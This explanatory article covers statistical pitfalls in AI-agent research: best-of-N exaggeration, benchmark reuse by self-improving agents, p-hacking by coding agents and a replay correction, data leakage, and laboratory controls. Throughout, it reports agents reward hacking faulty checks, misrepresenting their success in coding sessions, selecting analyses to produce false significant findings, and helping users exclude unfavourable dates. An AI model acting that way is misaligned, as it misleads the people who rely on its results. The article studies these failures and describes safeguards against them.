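Many checks give a score instead of a pass or fail. When a team picks the attempt with the highest score, that score usually exaggerates how good the attempt is. For example, if a team measures 100 compounds that all have a true value of 50, and the readings have a standard deviation of 10, the highest reading will be about 75 on average. With 1,000 such compounds, it will be about 82.

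The top scorer is still a reasonable choice when the compounds differ in true value. Suppose their true values vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 100 readings is about 78 on average, but that compound's true value is only about 56. It came first mostly because of a lucky reading, and that luck won't carry over to a second reading. Testing 1,000 compounds instead would add about eight points to the top reading but fewer than two to the winner's true value.

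The team could get slightly better results from the same 100 readings by measuring 25 compounds four times each. The highest average would be about 64, and the compound with that average would have a true value of about 57, slightly above that of the winner from 100 single readings. (All these figures assume bell-shaped variation.) When readings are this noisy, it is better to use some of them to repeat measurements than to test as many compounds as possible, even if an agent can propose endless candidates.

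How much a best score is exaggerated depends on the number of candidates, so anyone who reports the score should also report that number. Measuring the winner again removes the exaggeration, provided that the new measurement plays no part in choosing the winner.

### Reusing a benchmark

Self-improving agents often don't meet that condition. These agents propose changes to their own instructions, code or tools, run the changed version on a benchmark, and keep the change if the score rises. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains why they can keep changes that don't help. If an agent tries several changes in each round and keeps the top scorer, that score is likely to overstate the improvement, because picking the highest score favors lucky results. Over hundreds of rounds, some useless changes will also pass by luck, whatever test is used.

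Reusing the benchmark adds a subtler error, because the agent uses earlier scores to design later changes and so gradually adapts to the benchmark's particular tasks. Standard statistical corrections account for the number of tests, but they assume that the test data didn't influence the changes being tested.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a small language model tried to improve a program that classifies forest cover. It proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers scored every change on the same 2,000 examples. They used 50,000 other examples to check whether each accepted change had really helped. The table compares five rules for accepting changes, with 30 runs of each.

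| Rule | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that didn't help | Real improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest scorer if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 19% | 7.0 |
| Keep a population of the highest scorers | 14.3 | 21% | 6.7 |
| Require each change to pass a test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 2% | 6.5 |
| Divide the 5% over all 1,600 possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0% | 2.4 |
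| REUSE, the researchers' own method | 3.2 | 0% | 7.0 |

Enlarging the benchmark to 10,000 examples barely helped the simplest rule, which accepted 71 useless changes over the 30 runs, compared with 75 on the smaller benchmark.

REUSE tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any, and never the scores. The agent can then learn about the benchmark only through these decisions. The method counts every sequence of decisions that could have occurred and divides the permitted error among them. With a total limit of 5% and eight proposals per round, each comparison in the first round may have an error probability of at most

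0.05 × ½ × ½ ÷ 8 ≈ 0.0016

By round 101, after three accepted changes, this limit is below one in a quadrillion. If the old and new versions disagree on one task in ten, 2,000 tasks can reliably reveal an improvement of about 2.7 points in the first round, but by round 101 the improvement must be about 6 points. The agent can safely keep using the same benchmark, but it learns less and less from it, so the team will eventually need new tasks.

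The useless changes did little harm in this experiment. The simplest rule ended with the same real improvement as REUSE, and the benchmark overstated that improvement by only 0.4 points. But a useless change to a classifier has almost no consequences, and a later round can replace it. A rule that was wrong one time in five would do much more harm if each accepted change altered a laboratory's procedure or a patient's treatment.

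### How agents find a check's faults

Unlike random mistakes, a check's consistent mistakes favour particular behaviours, and training or searching for high scores will tend to find those behaviours. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting faults in the check instead of doing the task.

Training can spread a shortcut quickly. In a simple example, an agent honestly solves 10% of its tasks, and that share stays the same because the tasks are hard and each round brings new ones. One attempt in 100 takes a shortcut that gets a wrong answer past the check every time. If each round of training copies the attempts that passed, shortcuts make up 9% of attempts after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. Before training, an audit would have found that the check passed only about 1% of wrong answers, for a J of 0.99. The shortcut spreads because it works on every task, whereas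 an honest solution to one task may be little use on the next.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced the same effect in real training. They taught small models to do sums and planted different faults in an otherwise perfect check:

- When the check made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate.
- When it rejected right answers written in a certain format, the models first learned to avoid the format and then caught up.
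- When it accepted answers that were nearly right, the models soon produced so many near misses that almost everything passed, and improvement stopped.
- When it accepted any answer with a particular irrelevant feature, the result depended on the feature. One left first-attempt accuracy at 64%, and another drove it down to 0.6%, compared with 86% for a perfect check.

The check in the worst case accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so its initial error rate was little warning of the outcome. That depended on how often the models already produced the feature that fooled the check and how much the feature raised their reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a further test in which a feature that fooled the check only half the time never came to dominate the models' answers.

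The sums and the faults were artificial, but real checks have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs in mathematics collapsed when a language model was the judge. But in another study they cover, gaps in the unit tests raised a model's training score by more than eight points without affecting its accuracy on new problems.

Deliberately searching for faults in a check also reveals some that occasional wrong answers would miss. In one audit in the same review, an attacker looked for programs that were known to be wrong but passed a widely used set of software tests. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. An agent that sees its score and tries again is doing much the same search, even if nobody has trained it to cheat.

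The check may catch a smaller share of wrong answers as the agent improves. One judge in the review rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A team that measured the judge's errors before training would then have to measure them again on wrong answers from the trained agent.

Some models cheat much more often than others. Gupta and Joshi cite rates from 0% to 22.3% for 13 leading models whose use of software tools was graded by scripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 everyday coding sessions. The tasks and definitions differ too much to compare these figures directly, but rates vary enough across the 13 models that a team should look up or measure the rate for the model it plans to use.

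Even a low rate of false passes can distort the results on hard tasks. If an agent honestly solves 10% of them and gets a false solution past the check on another 4%, more than a quarter of its apparent successes are false. The final score doesn't distinguish real successes from false ones, so someone has to look at how the agent reached its answers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) urges evaluators to search the records of agents' runs for cheating, which includes using information that an agent wouldn't have in the real setting. People at NIST reviewed every case of successful cheating they reported, but they warn that their search tool may have missed others, so the true rate could be higher than the measured one.

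## Keeping chance results out of agents' data analysis

An agent can analyse data without cheating or making a mistake in its code and still report an effect that doesn't exist. Scientists guard against this with the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 5% of tests for a non-existent effect come out significant by chance, but only if the analyst chose the test without looking at the data.

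### How choosing an analysis spoils its p-value

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent that studies whether a higher minimum wage affects employment. The agent has data on teenagers and adults, sees a bigger change among teenagers and reports that result. Suppose the wage had no effect on either group and the two tests are independent. Each test has a 5% chance of being significant, but the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. An agent that always reports the more significant group will therefore find a false effect almost twice as often as its p-values imply. With 20 tests to choose from, the chance is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%.

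An agent can mistake a chance result for a real effect even if it is honest and runs only one test. If it tests only teenagers because a chart showed a big change among them, and would have tested adults had the chart looked different, it has used the same data to choose the question and to answer it.

Human researchers do this too, but an agent can try hundreds of analyses in one session. In an early 2026 survey that Gunsilius and colleagues cite, 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, already regularly used agents that write and run code.

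### Four agents and a job programme that did nothing

To measure the problem, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated randomised trials of an employment-support programme, each with 2,000 participants. Half the people at each of four sites received the programme. It had no effect on any of the nine outcomes in the data, which included employment, earnings and psychological distress six and twelve months later.

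The researchers asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. Each agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and how to adjust for their backgrounds. The researchers also told each agent to discuss how its finding was exploratory. Each agent analysed 100 such datasets, though a few runs failed.

| Agent | Main finding was significant | Of these, report's opening said the finding fails | Of these, opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
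|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 18% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 65% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 54% | 35% |

A test chosen in advance would have found an effect in about 5% of the datasets. Each of the agents' analyses was valid on its own. The researchers took programs that Luna had written for such trials and ran them on new data with no effect, and only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The false findings came from choosing the analysis to suit the dataset.

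The two Claude models often warned their readers, but a reader who ignored every finding that opened with a statement that it had failed would still have accepted a false effect from either model in about a quarter of the datasets.

At these rates, a reported finding is weak evidence. Suppose a team gives an agent 1,000 datasets, 100 of which contain a real effect, and the agent detects 90% of those effects. With Opus's false-positive rate of 54%, it reports 90 true findings and 486 false ones, so only about 16% of its findings are true. The 90% detection rate is an assumption, but the researchers measured Luna's. Luna reported a significant finding in every trial to which they had added a real effect, and in 98% of those without one. A significant finding from Luna would therefore barely raise the probability that a dataset contains a real effect above the initial 10%.

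The request for a compelling finding probably raised these rates, since a team that asked only whether the programme increased employment would leave the agent less to choose from. The researchers also took data from three published experiments, on a workplace wellness scheme, financial information for mothers and ethical shopping, and replaced the real treatment with a random label. Luna reported a significant effect of the label in 99 of 102 datasets, so the artificial data didn't cause the earlier false findings.

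### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of the data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and saves a program that repeats only its chosen analysis. Say it chose teenagers and got a p-value of 0.03.
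2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants at a time, and runs the saved program on each. This takes very little computing.
3. The researcher separates the favourable subsamples, where the p-value is 0.03 or less, from the rest.
4. Fresh copies of the agent analyse subsamples from both groups. They get the original instructions and nothing that would show they are replays.
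5. Each copy writes down the analysis it chose and then compares it with the original. The two match if they use the same statistical model and test the same hypothesis, even if the code differs.
6. The researcher corrects the p-value according to how much more often the copies chose the original analysis on favourable subsamples.

Suppose the copies chose teenagers on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. Among 1,000 datasets with no real effect, about 30 would give a p-value of 0.03 or less for teenagers. The agent would report the result for teenagers on 60% of those 30, or 18, and on 20% of the other 970, or 194. So 18 of its 212 reports about teenagers, or 8.5%, would have a p-value that low by chance, and the corrected p-value is 0.085.

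In general, if a is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent repeats its choice and b is the share of the others,

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The agent in the example chose teenagers on 60% of favourable datasets and 21.2% of all datasets. Gunsilius and colleagues call the ratio of these figures, 2.8, the selection multiplier, and the corrected p-value is 2.8 times the original. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

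A limited number of replays gives only an estimate of the multiplier, so the researchers call a finding significant only if the upper 95% confidence limit of its corrected p-value is below 0.05. The table shows how often Luna's findings were significant with 240 replays per analysis.

| Simulated trials | Agent's own p-value | Corrected p-value | Test of employment chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
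| No effect | 98% | 2% | 5% by design |
| Programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 79% |
| Programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 88% | 99% |

With 640 replays, the false-positive rate was 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. In the three published experiments with a random label, the correction lowered the rate from 97% to 6%.

The corrections were often large, with a median multiplier of 19 in the trials with no effect. In those trials, Luna repeated its original choice on 10% of favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others. In 19 of 99 trials, no replay repeated the original choice. The method cannot produce an estimate in these cases, so it counts the finding as not significant.

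If a corrected test has a false-positive rate of 5% and detects half of the real effects, the 1,000 datasets in the earlier example produce 50 true findings and 45 false ones. About 53% of the findings are true, but the team misses the other 50 real effects.

### Replays of two published studies

In 1994, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger published a study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the data and asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Luna reported that the increase had added about three full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

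In nearly 3,000 replays, Luna chose this analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.043, but its upper limit is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the test. Two choices explained most of the significance: how to measure employment, and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. Luna chose each option at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result. Yet two stronger AI models reviewed the replays' methods and passed 99.5% of them. Reviewing the methods can't reveal this problem, because each choice is defensible by itself.

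Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier very close to 1 on the same data. In 97% of its replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result, and in its original analysis it explained that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data hardly changed the multiplier. However, it reported false effects in 74% of the job-programme trials, so an agent's restraint on one dataset does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

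The other application concerns whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Luna received survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries, and a team that favoured more open immigration asked it for a policy brief. It tested six welfare questions, found a negative association with immigration in all six, and led with support for the unemployed because that estimate was the clearest. In its notes, Luna described the extra tests as a check of breadth, not a search for results. But in 1,000 replays, the multiplier was 2.4, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The result remained significant even at the corrected p-value's upper limit, so correcting for selection doesn't always remove a finding.

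The team's politics had little influence on Luna, which led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs for this team and 11 of 20 for a team that wanted less immigration. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had often found results that suited the political views in its instructions. Newer models resisted that kind of pressure but still preferred significant results.

### What the replays assume and cost

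The correction is reliable only under certain conditions:

- The multiplier must be about the same on small subsamples as on the full dataset. A weak effect that attracts the agent's attention in 2,000 records may be invisible in 200, and more replays won't fix the mismatch.
- The agent must choose the original analysis often enough to measure. A request to "find something interesting" can lead to a different analysis almost every time.
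- The program must be correct, and the agent must describe its analysis accurately. The researchers had a stronger model check Luna's descriptions in the minimum-wage study.
- Nobody may change the instructions after seeing results. A researcher who reads a draft and asks for another subgroup has made a choice that the replays can't repeat.
- The data must consist of independent units, such as people, restaurants or whole countries. The method doesn't yet cover time series or maps.

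Almost all of the computation goes into running the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved program took to run. Computing a single p-value took 1,000 replays in one application and about 3,000 in the other. The researchers used a small pilot to decide how many replays each group of subsamples should get, which reduced the number needed by a factor of three to five.

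Someone outside the team would also need the agent's exact model, tools and instructions. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that only 38% of the 24 systems it examined release the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, so outsiders probably couldn't apply the correction to most of them.

### Why the agents' own corrections failed

A simpler remedy is to raise the p-value to account for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies it by that number, and Holm's correction is a slightly less strict version. Agents often apply these corrections without being asked. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70.

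These corrections are valid only if the analyst fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis that might end up in the report. The agents instead counted the tests they happened to run, and that number depended on the data. Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194 across subsamples of the restaurants. At least a quarter of its replays chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26, and together the replays chose 129 different analyses. A complete list would therefore be far longer than 26. Correcting for 26 tests was already enough to make the finding non-significant, and correcting for 38 would raise the p-value from 0.027 to the maximum of 1. The replay method, which corrects only for how much the choice of analysis depended on the result, gave 0.053.

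The agents were also inconsistent in using corrected p-values. In the job-programme trials with no effect, Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple testing, with a median of 312 to 378 tests, while Luna corrected 58%. But the agents never returned the corrected p-value for their main finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports gave it in the opening.

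When an effect was real, Sol's inconsistent use of corrections determined whether the finding survived. In 49 trials with a moderate effect, Sol chose the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and didn't correct at all in the other nine. Sol kept 30 of the 49 effects in its own verdicts, while correcting for its choice of that analysis kept 39.

### Leaks that raise an agent's score

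Replays can't help if the analysis is faulty. A common fault is data leakage, in which a model trains on information that it wouldn't have when making real predictions, or on its test data. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* identifies leakage as a pervasive cause of failed replications in fields that use machine learning. Agents didn't create this problem, but leakage raises the scores they often work towards.

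SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarises a study of 220 data-science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or an invalid test of the model, and stronger models and more elaborate software didn't prevent these failures. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher accuracy, so a team that chose the most accurate solution would be more likely to choose a faulty one. The summary doesn't give the size of this effect, but other work has measured it in finance.

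In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built prediction models from data divided into periods and stated how well they expected to score. Each target covered 20 days, so the targets of neighbouring periods overlapped. An agent that set aside random periods for testing had therefore already trained its model on near-copies of them. In 26 of the 28 runs where this happened, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it received. When the instructions required a gap between training and test periods, no claim was more than 0.049 too high. When agents chose the test method themselves, Claude Sonnet set aside random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Claude Opus in five and Claude Fable in none. A line in the instructions therefore prevented large overestimates without a switch to a better model.

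A data split without leaks can still be unrepresentative. In the same study, 96% of valid runs scored below zero on a practice period, but 98% scored above zero in all four later rounds.

Spotting other leaks requires knowledge of the subject. *AdaPRA* (2026), which presents a system for reviewing agents' data analysis, describes an agent that tested an earthquake model on randomly chosen moments in a seismic recording after training it on data from just before and after those moments. Another agent predicted a molecular property from components of that same property.

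Medical records contain many such traps. A model for predicting sepsis will look excellent if its inputs include an antibiotic that doctors ordered after diagnosing sepsis. *LeakBench* (2026) found that agents optimising a score for predicting patients' risks tend to select information from after the moment of prediction. Its check traces where each input came from and fails the model if any input's origin is unknown.

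Agents that do machine-learning research have similar faults. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. The systems used test data during training and picked easier benchmarks over representative ones.

Leakage can also distort a test of the agent itself. Many data-science benchmarks reuse public competitions whose winning solutions are online. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that existing systems with web search aren't reported to block material about the task they are solving. An agent may therefore score well by finding a published solution, which it couldn't do for a new problem.

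### Company experiments

Technology companies test changes to their products through A/B testing, which shows two versions to randomly chosen users. Meta built an agent to help staff retrieve and diagnose the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that prevents many errors. The agent chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code computes every number in its reports, and the reporting tool rejects any table it can't trace to that code.

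Even when the agent's arithmetic was correct, its analysis could be selective. In some sessions, it recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked it for any seven-day period with a significant result, or for a valid reason to exclude a particular date, and it occasionally supplied one. If a change has no effect, the chance that at least one of four separate weeks looks significant is about 19%, and trying every overlapping week raises it further. The agent can do in seconds a search that once took an analyst hours.

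Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or dates, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments that staff extended after seeing the results. Daley and colleagues still allow unrestricted searches for debugging. In one case, the agent took ten minutes to discover that a measure was being counted twice, an investigation that would otherwise have stayed open for a day. But under their rule, a decision to launch a product should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration that the team fixed before the experiment began.

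### Preventing the problem before the analysis

Meta's rule for launches is a form of preregistration, which means fixing the hypothesis and the analysis in writing before anyone sees the data. A team can put the whole plan in the agent's instructions. In the job-programme trials, a test chosen in advance needed no replays and detected the smaller effect 79% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the replay correction. But the team has to know what to test. If it had preregistered psychological distress, it would have missed the effect on employment.

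Data splitting lets the agent explore freely on one part of the data and then test a single finding on the rest. With an even split, the final test has only half the participants. In the job-programme trials, that test would detect the smaller effect about 50% of the time and the larger one about 86% of the time, if the agent always chose employment as the outcome to test after exploring the first half. The agent would sometimes choose a different outcome, so the real rates would be somewhat lower.

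| Method | Detects the smaller effect | Detects the larger effect | Runs of the agent | When a team can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered test | 79% | 99% | 1 | When it knows the question in advance |
| Half for exploring, half for testing | At most about 50% | At most about 86% | 1 | Before the agent has seen the second half |
| Replay correction | 49.5% | 88% | About 240 | After the agent has used all the data |

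Splitting performs nearly as well as the replay correction here, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Replays make more sense when the agent has already seen all the data, or when there are too few independent units to split, such as 46 countries.

An agent that tests many hypotheses also needs a limit on the errors that accumulate. The false discovery rate is the average share of reported findings that are false. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built software that limits this rate while an agent tests one hypothesis after another. It uses a rule called LORD, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends part of the budget, and each discovery adds to it. The significance threshold for test number t is

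threshold = γ(t) × W + (α − W) × (sum of γ(t − s) over every earlier discovery s)

Here α is the target rate, W is the starting budget, and the γ values are weights that shrink over time and add up to 1. In Sargsyan's example, α is 0.05, W is 0.005, and an agent tries five ways to improve a program that classifies wines.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
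| 2 | 0.048 | 0.0025 | Not significant |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.0029 | Not significant |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.00093 | Not significant |

The second result would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. Its own threshold is nine times the first result's because it follows a discovery, but it is still far stricter than 0.05. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the findings were false when every test used 0.05, compared with about 1% under LORD. The target was 5%, so the rule was stricter than necessary and probably missed some real effects.

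Sargsyan also proved a slightly weaker form of LORD's guarantee in Lean. The proof assumes that each p-value is valid, which it won't be if the agent tries 30 analyses in private and submits the best. So the software doesn't let the agent compute its own p-values. The agent's code receives only the exploration data, and fixed code then tests each hypothesis on separate data reserved for it.

For stronger protection, Sargsyan built a sandbox in which the reserved files don't exist while the agent's code runs. Code in the sandbox couldn't read the files even when given their exact location. The case studies with the full system didn't yet use the sandbox, and it can't hide public data that the agent could load from a standard code library.

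Reserving separate data for each hypothesis limits how many an agent can test. An agent testing 2,000 hypotheses on a hospital's records of 10,000 patients would have only five patients for each.

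## Running laboratory experiments with agents

An agent with access to a laboratory can collect new data for each hypothesis instead of dividing up old records. But Zitnik argues that biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. A faulty experiment can also give the same wrong answer every time the agent repeats it. Laboratories guard against this with controls, which are extra samples or measurements that should give predictable results when the experiment is working.

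### One cycle of an experiment

In each cycle, the agent designs an experiment and writes instructions for a robot. An instrument measures the samples, and the agent interprets the readings and designs the next round. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous protocols among the problems of biological experiments. A team running the antibiotic screen could look for these problems as follows.

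| Step | Possible error | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The agent's choices are no better than chance | Compounds picked at random from the same library |
| Robot instructions | A pipette delivers the wrong volume | Dye in place of the compound, so that colour shows the volume |
| Measurement | The robot added no bacteria | Negative control: bacteria without any drug |
| Measurement | The test can't detect a working drug | Positive control: an established antibiotic |
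| Measurement | Readings scatter at random | Replicates: the same compound in several wells |
| Measurement | Wells at the edge of the plate dry out | Random positions on the plate |
| Measurement | A dark compound makes a well look cloudy | A second measuring method, such as counting colonies |
| Interpretation | The agent explains away a failed control | A rule, written beforehand, for discarding a plate |
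| Next design | The agent builds on a false result | Earlier hits, tested again beside the new compounds |

The negative control should turn cloudy. If it stays clear, every other clear well on the plate is suspect. The positive control should stay clear, and if it doesn't, the plate is no evidence against the compounds that appeared to fail. Screening laboratories often combine the two in one number, the Z′ factor:

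Z′ = 1 − 3 × (standard deviation of positives + standard deviation of negatives) / (difference between their averages)

If the negative controls average 100 units of cloudiness with a standard deviation of 6, and the positive controls average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, Z′ is 1 − 30/90, or 0.67. Laboratories usually want at least 0.5. An agent can calculate Z′ before it looks at the results for its own compounds, and repeat the plate if Z′ is too low.

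Position matters because 36 of the wells on a standard 96-well plate are at the edge, where liquid evaporates faster. An agent that fills the plate in rank order will put its top 12 compounds in the top row, and evaporation could make them all look better or worse than the rest. Random placement turns this systematic error into random variation, which replicates can average out.

Replicates can't fix an error that affects them all in the same way. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes two such errors in tests with food dye at Google. The paper's system, VERID, keeps a running software model of the robot's workbench and simulates each set of instructions before the robot carries it out.

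In one test, an agent had to dilute four dyes repeatedly, halving the concentration at each step. The concentration of three of the dyes fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 per step. At 1.45 per step, ten steps would dilute a drug about 41-fold instead of the intended 1,024-fold, so the last dose would be about 25 times higher than intended. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator then watched the video and saw that some pipette tips were pressing against the bottom of the well, which also contributed. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed how it mixed, the concentration fell by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99 per step.

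The other error began with a sensible correction. The agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of dye, but the simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent therefore mixed the dye with seven tips and left the eighth dry. Later, the eighth channel seemed to deliver 28% to 47% less dye than the others, as if it were broken.

To find the cause, the agent first repeated the transfer with eight dry tips, and all the channels delivered the same amount. It then mixed with channels 2 to 8 and left channel 1 dry, and the shortfall moved to channel 1. The dry channel had delivered the correct amount. The other seven had delivered about 41% too much because mixing left a film of dye inside their tips, which later washed into the wells. Repeating the original procedure would have made the eighth channel look broken every time.

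### Google's DNA binders

A second Google team tested whether agents could learn from several rounds of real measurements. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold into shapes that bind to a protein. The targets were thrombin, a clotting protein with several known aptamers, and myoglobin, a muscle protein with no natural groove for DNA. Google announced both projects on 16 October 2026 in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*.

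Each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per design. The agents proposed roughly 1,000 DNA strands, and a supplier made them as one mixture. People in the lab added the mixture to magnetic beads coated with the target protein, washed away the loose DNA and sequenced what remained. A strand that was more common after washing than before had stuck to something, though not necessarily to the protein.

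The team also tested the strands on bare beads with no protein and corrected for those that stuck to the beads themselves. After the second round, the corrected hit rate among new myoglobin designs had fallen from 10.2% (20 of 196) to 3.7% (9 of 244). Before the correction, the agents had seemed to be getting better at designing strands that bind myoglobin, because the share of the mixture that had become at least twice as common rose from 6.5% to 12.4%.

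Of 700 strands compared, 89 bound to myoglobin, but the agents had designed 72 of those for something else. Strands designed for other purposes bound to myoglobin more often (13.9%) than strands designed for myoglobin (9.3%). The designs were sticky and did not specifically recognise the target.

The agent that analysed the data found that 97% of the unwanted binders were G-quadruplexes, four-stranded folds that form in DNA with many guanines. Published collections of aptamers contain a lot of them, and the first round had rewarded them too. The agents then changed their rules for myoglobin:

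- They limited G-quadruplexes without a supporting stem to 15% of the designs. In the end, these made up only 1.3%.
- They devoted 72.3% of the designs to other shapes.
- They stopped using the confidence score of a program that predicts how DNA and protein fit together, because it favoured sticky strands.

In the third round, 184 of 549 new designs (33.5%) bound to myoglobin. The best evidence for the agents' diagnosis is a comparison within this round, because all the designs went through the same test. Fewer than 3% of the remaining G-quadruplexes bound, compared with about 45% of the designs with other shapes. The agents had also included 25 designs with high scores from the program they no longer trusted, and none of these bound.

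Cutts and colleagues report that specificity, the share of myoglobin binders that the agents had designed for myoglobin, fell from 75.0% to 19.1% and then recovered to 72.4%. Part of that recovery occurred because the mixture contained a larger share of myoglobin designs in the third round. The hit rate doesn't have this problem, so it is a better measure of the agents' progress.

The controls were much stronger for thrombin than for myoglobin.

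| Control | Thrombin | Myoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| Published aptamers (positive control) | 4 of 4 bound | 0 of 4 bound |
| Random strands (negative control) | 0 of 53 counted as hits | 0 of 53 counted as hits |
| Agreement between two operators on which strands stuck, before the bead correction | 77.4% | 90.4% |
| Second method: strands made and measured one at a time | 6 of 8 bound more at higher concentrations | Not done |

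The missing positive control is a weakness in the myoglobin result. The published aptamers may have failed, as the agents suggested, because this experiment used different conditions from the original ones, but nobody has shown that the test can detect a known myoglobin binder or confirmed the new binders by another method. For thrombin, a second method agreed closely with the first, with a correlation of 0.90. The four strongest binders were all modified versions of published aptamers, while the designs made from scratch bound weakly or not measurably.

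The case shows that agents can use control data to recognise a misleading result, explain it and improve the next round. A prediction model trained on the early data, before the bead correction, shows what would have happened without the controls. It learned to score runs of guanine highly and then ranked later designs the wrong way round.

But we can't tell from one campaign how often agents would catch such an error, or whether the job needed an agent at all. Cutts and colleagues didn't compare their agents with a simpler search program or with agents that received no feedback. They also used a different agent system in the first round, so some of the later improvement may come from better software. People ran the bench work and kept its conditions fixed, so it's unclear whether an agent planning its own experiment would have included the bare beads. The team also hasn't tested whether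 the strands can distinguish myoglobin from close relatives such as haemoglobin.

### Testing agents' judgement at the bench

Two benchmarks from late 2026 test parts of the cycle on many cases instead of one. OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench on 6 November in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, with 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw data from real experiments. OpenAI made it with Ligo, an enzyme design company, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技. The data include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings, and the agent has to find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

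GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points across tasks, up from 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, Astra correctly identified two patterns of DNA bands but matched them to the wrong experiments, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, ending about 12% above the reference count. These errors partly canceled out, so checking only the total would underestimate them.

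Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), from the company Gamow Labs, built *LabBench* from 20 decisions in the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the evidence available at the time, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and had to commit to a next step. They graded the agents' answers on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task, based on what the laboratory had decided. Biologists checked every task.

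GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. All five agents failed to meet the same 182 of the 406 criteria, so asking other agents for a second opinion would often have failed.

The agents were better at explaining old experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but 21% of those about choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In a drug study, for example, one compound triggered an early stress signal in dying cells, but it was unclear whether the signal caused the deaths or just accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second instead of first.

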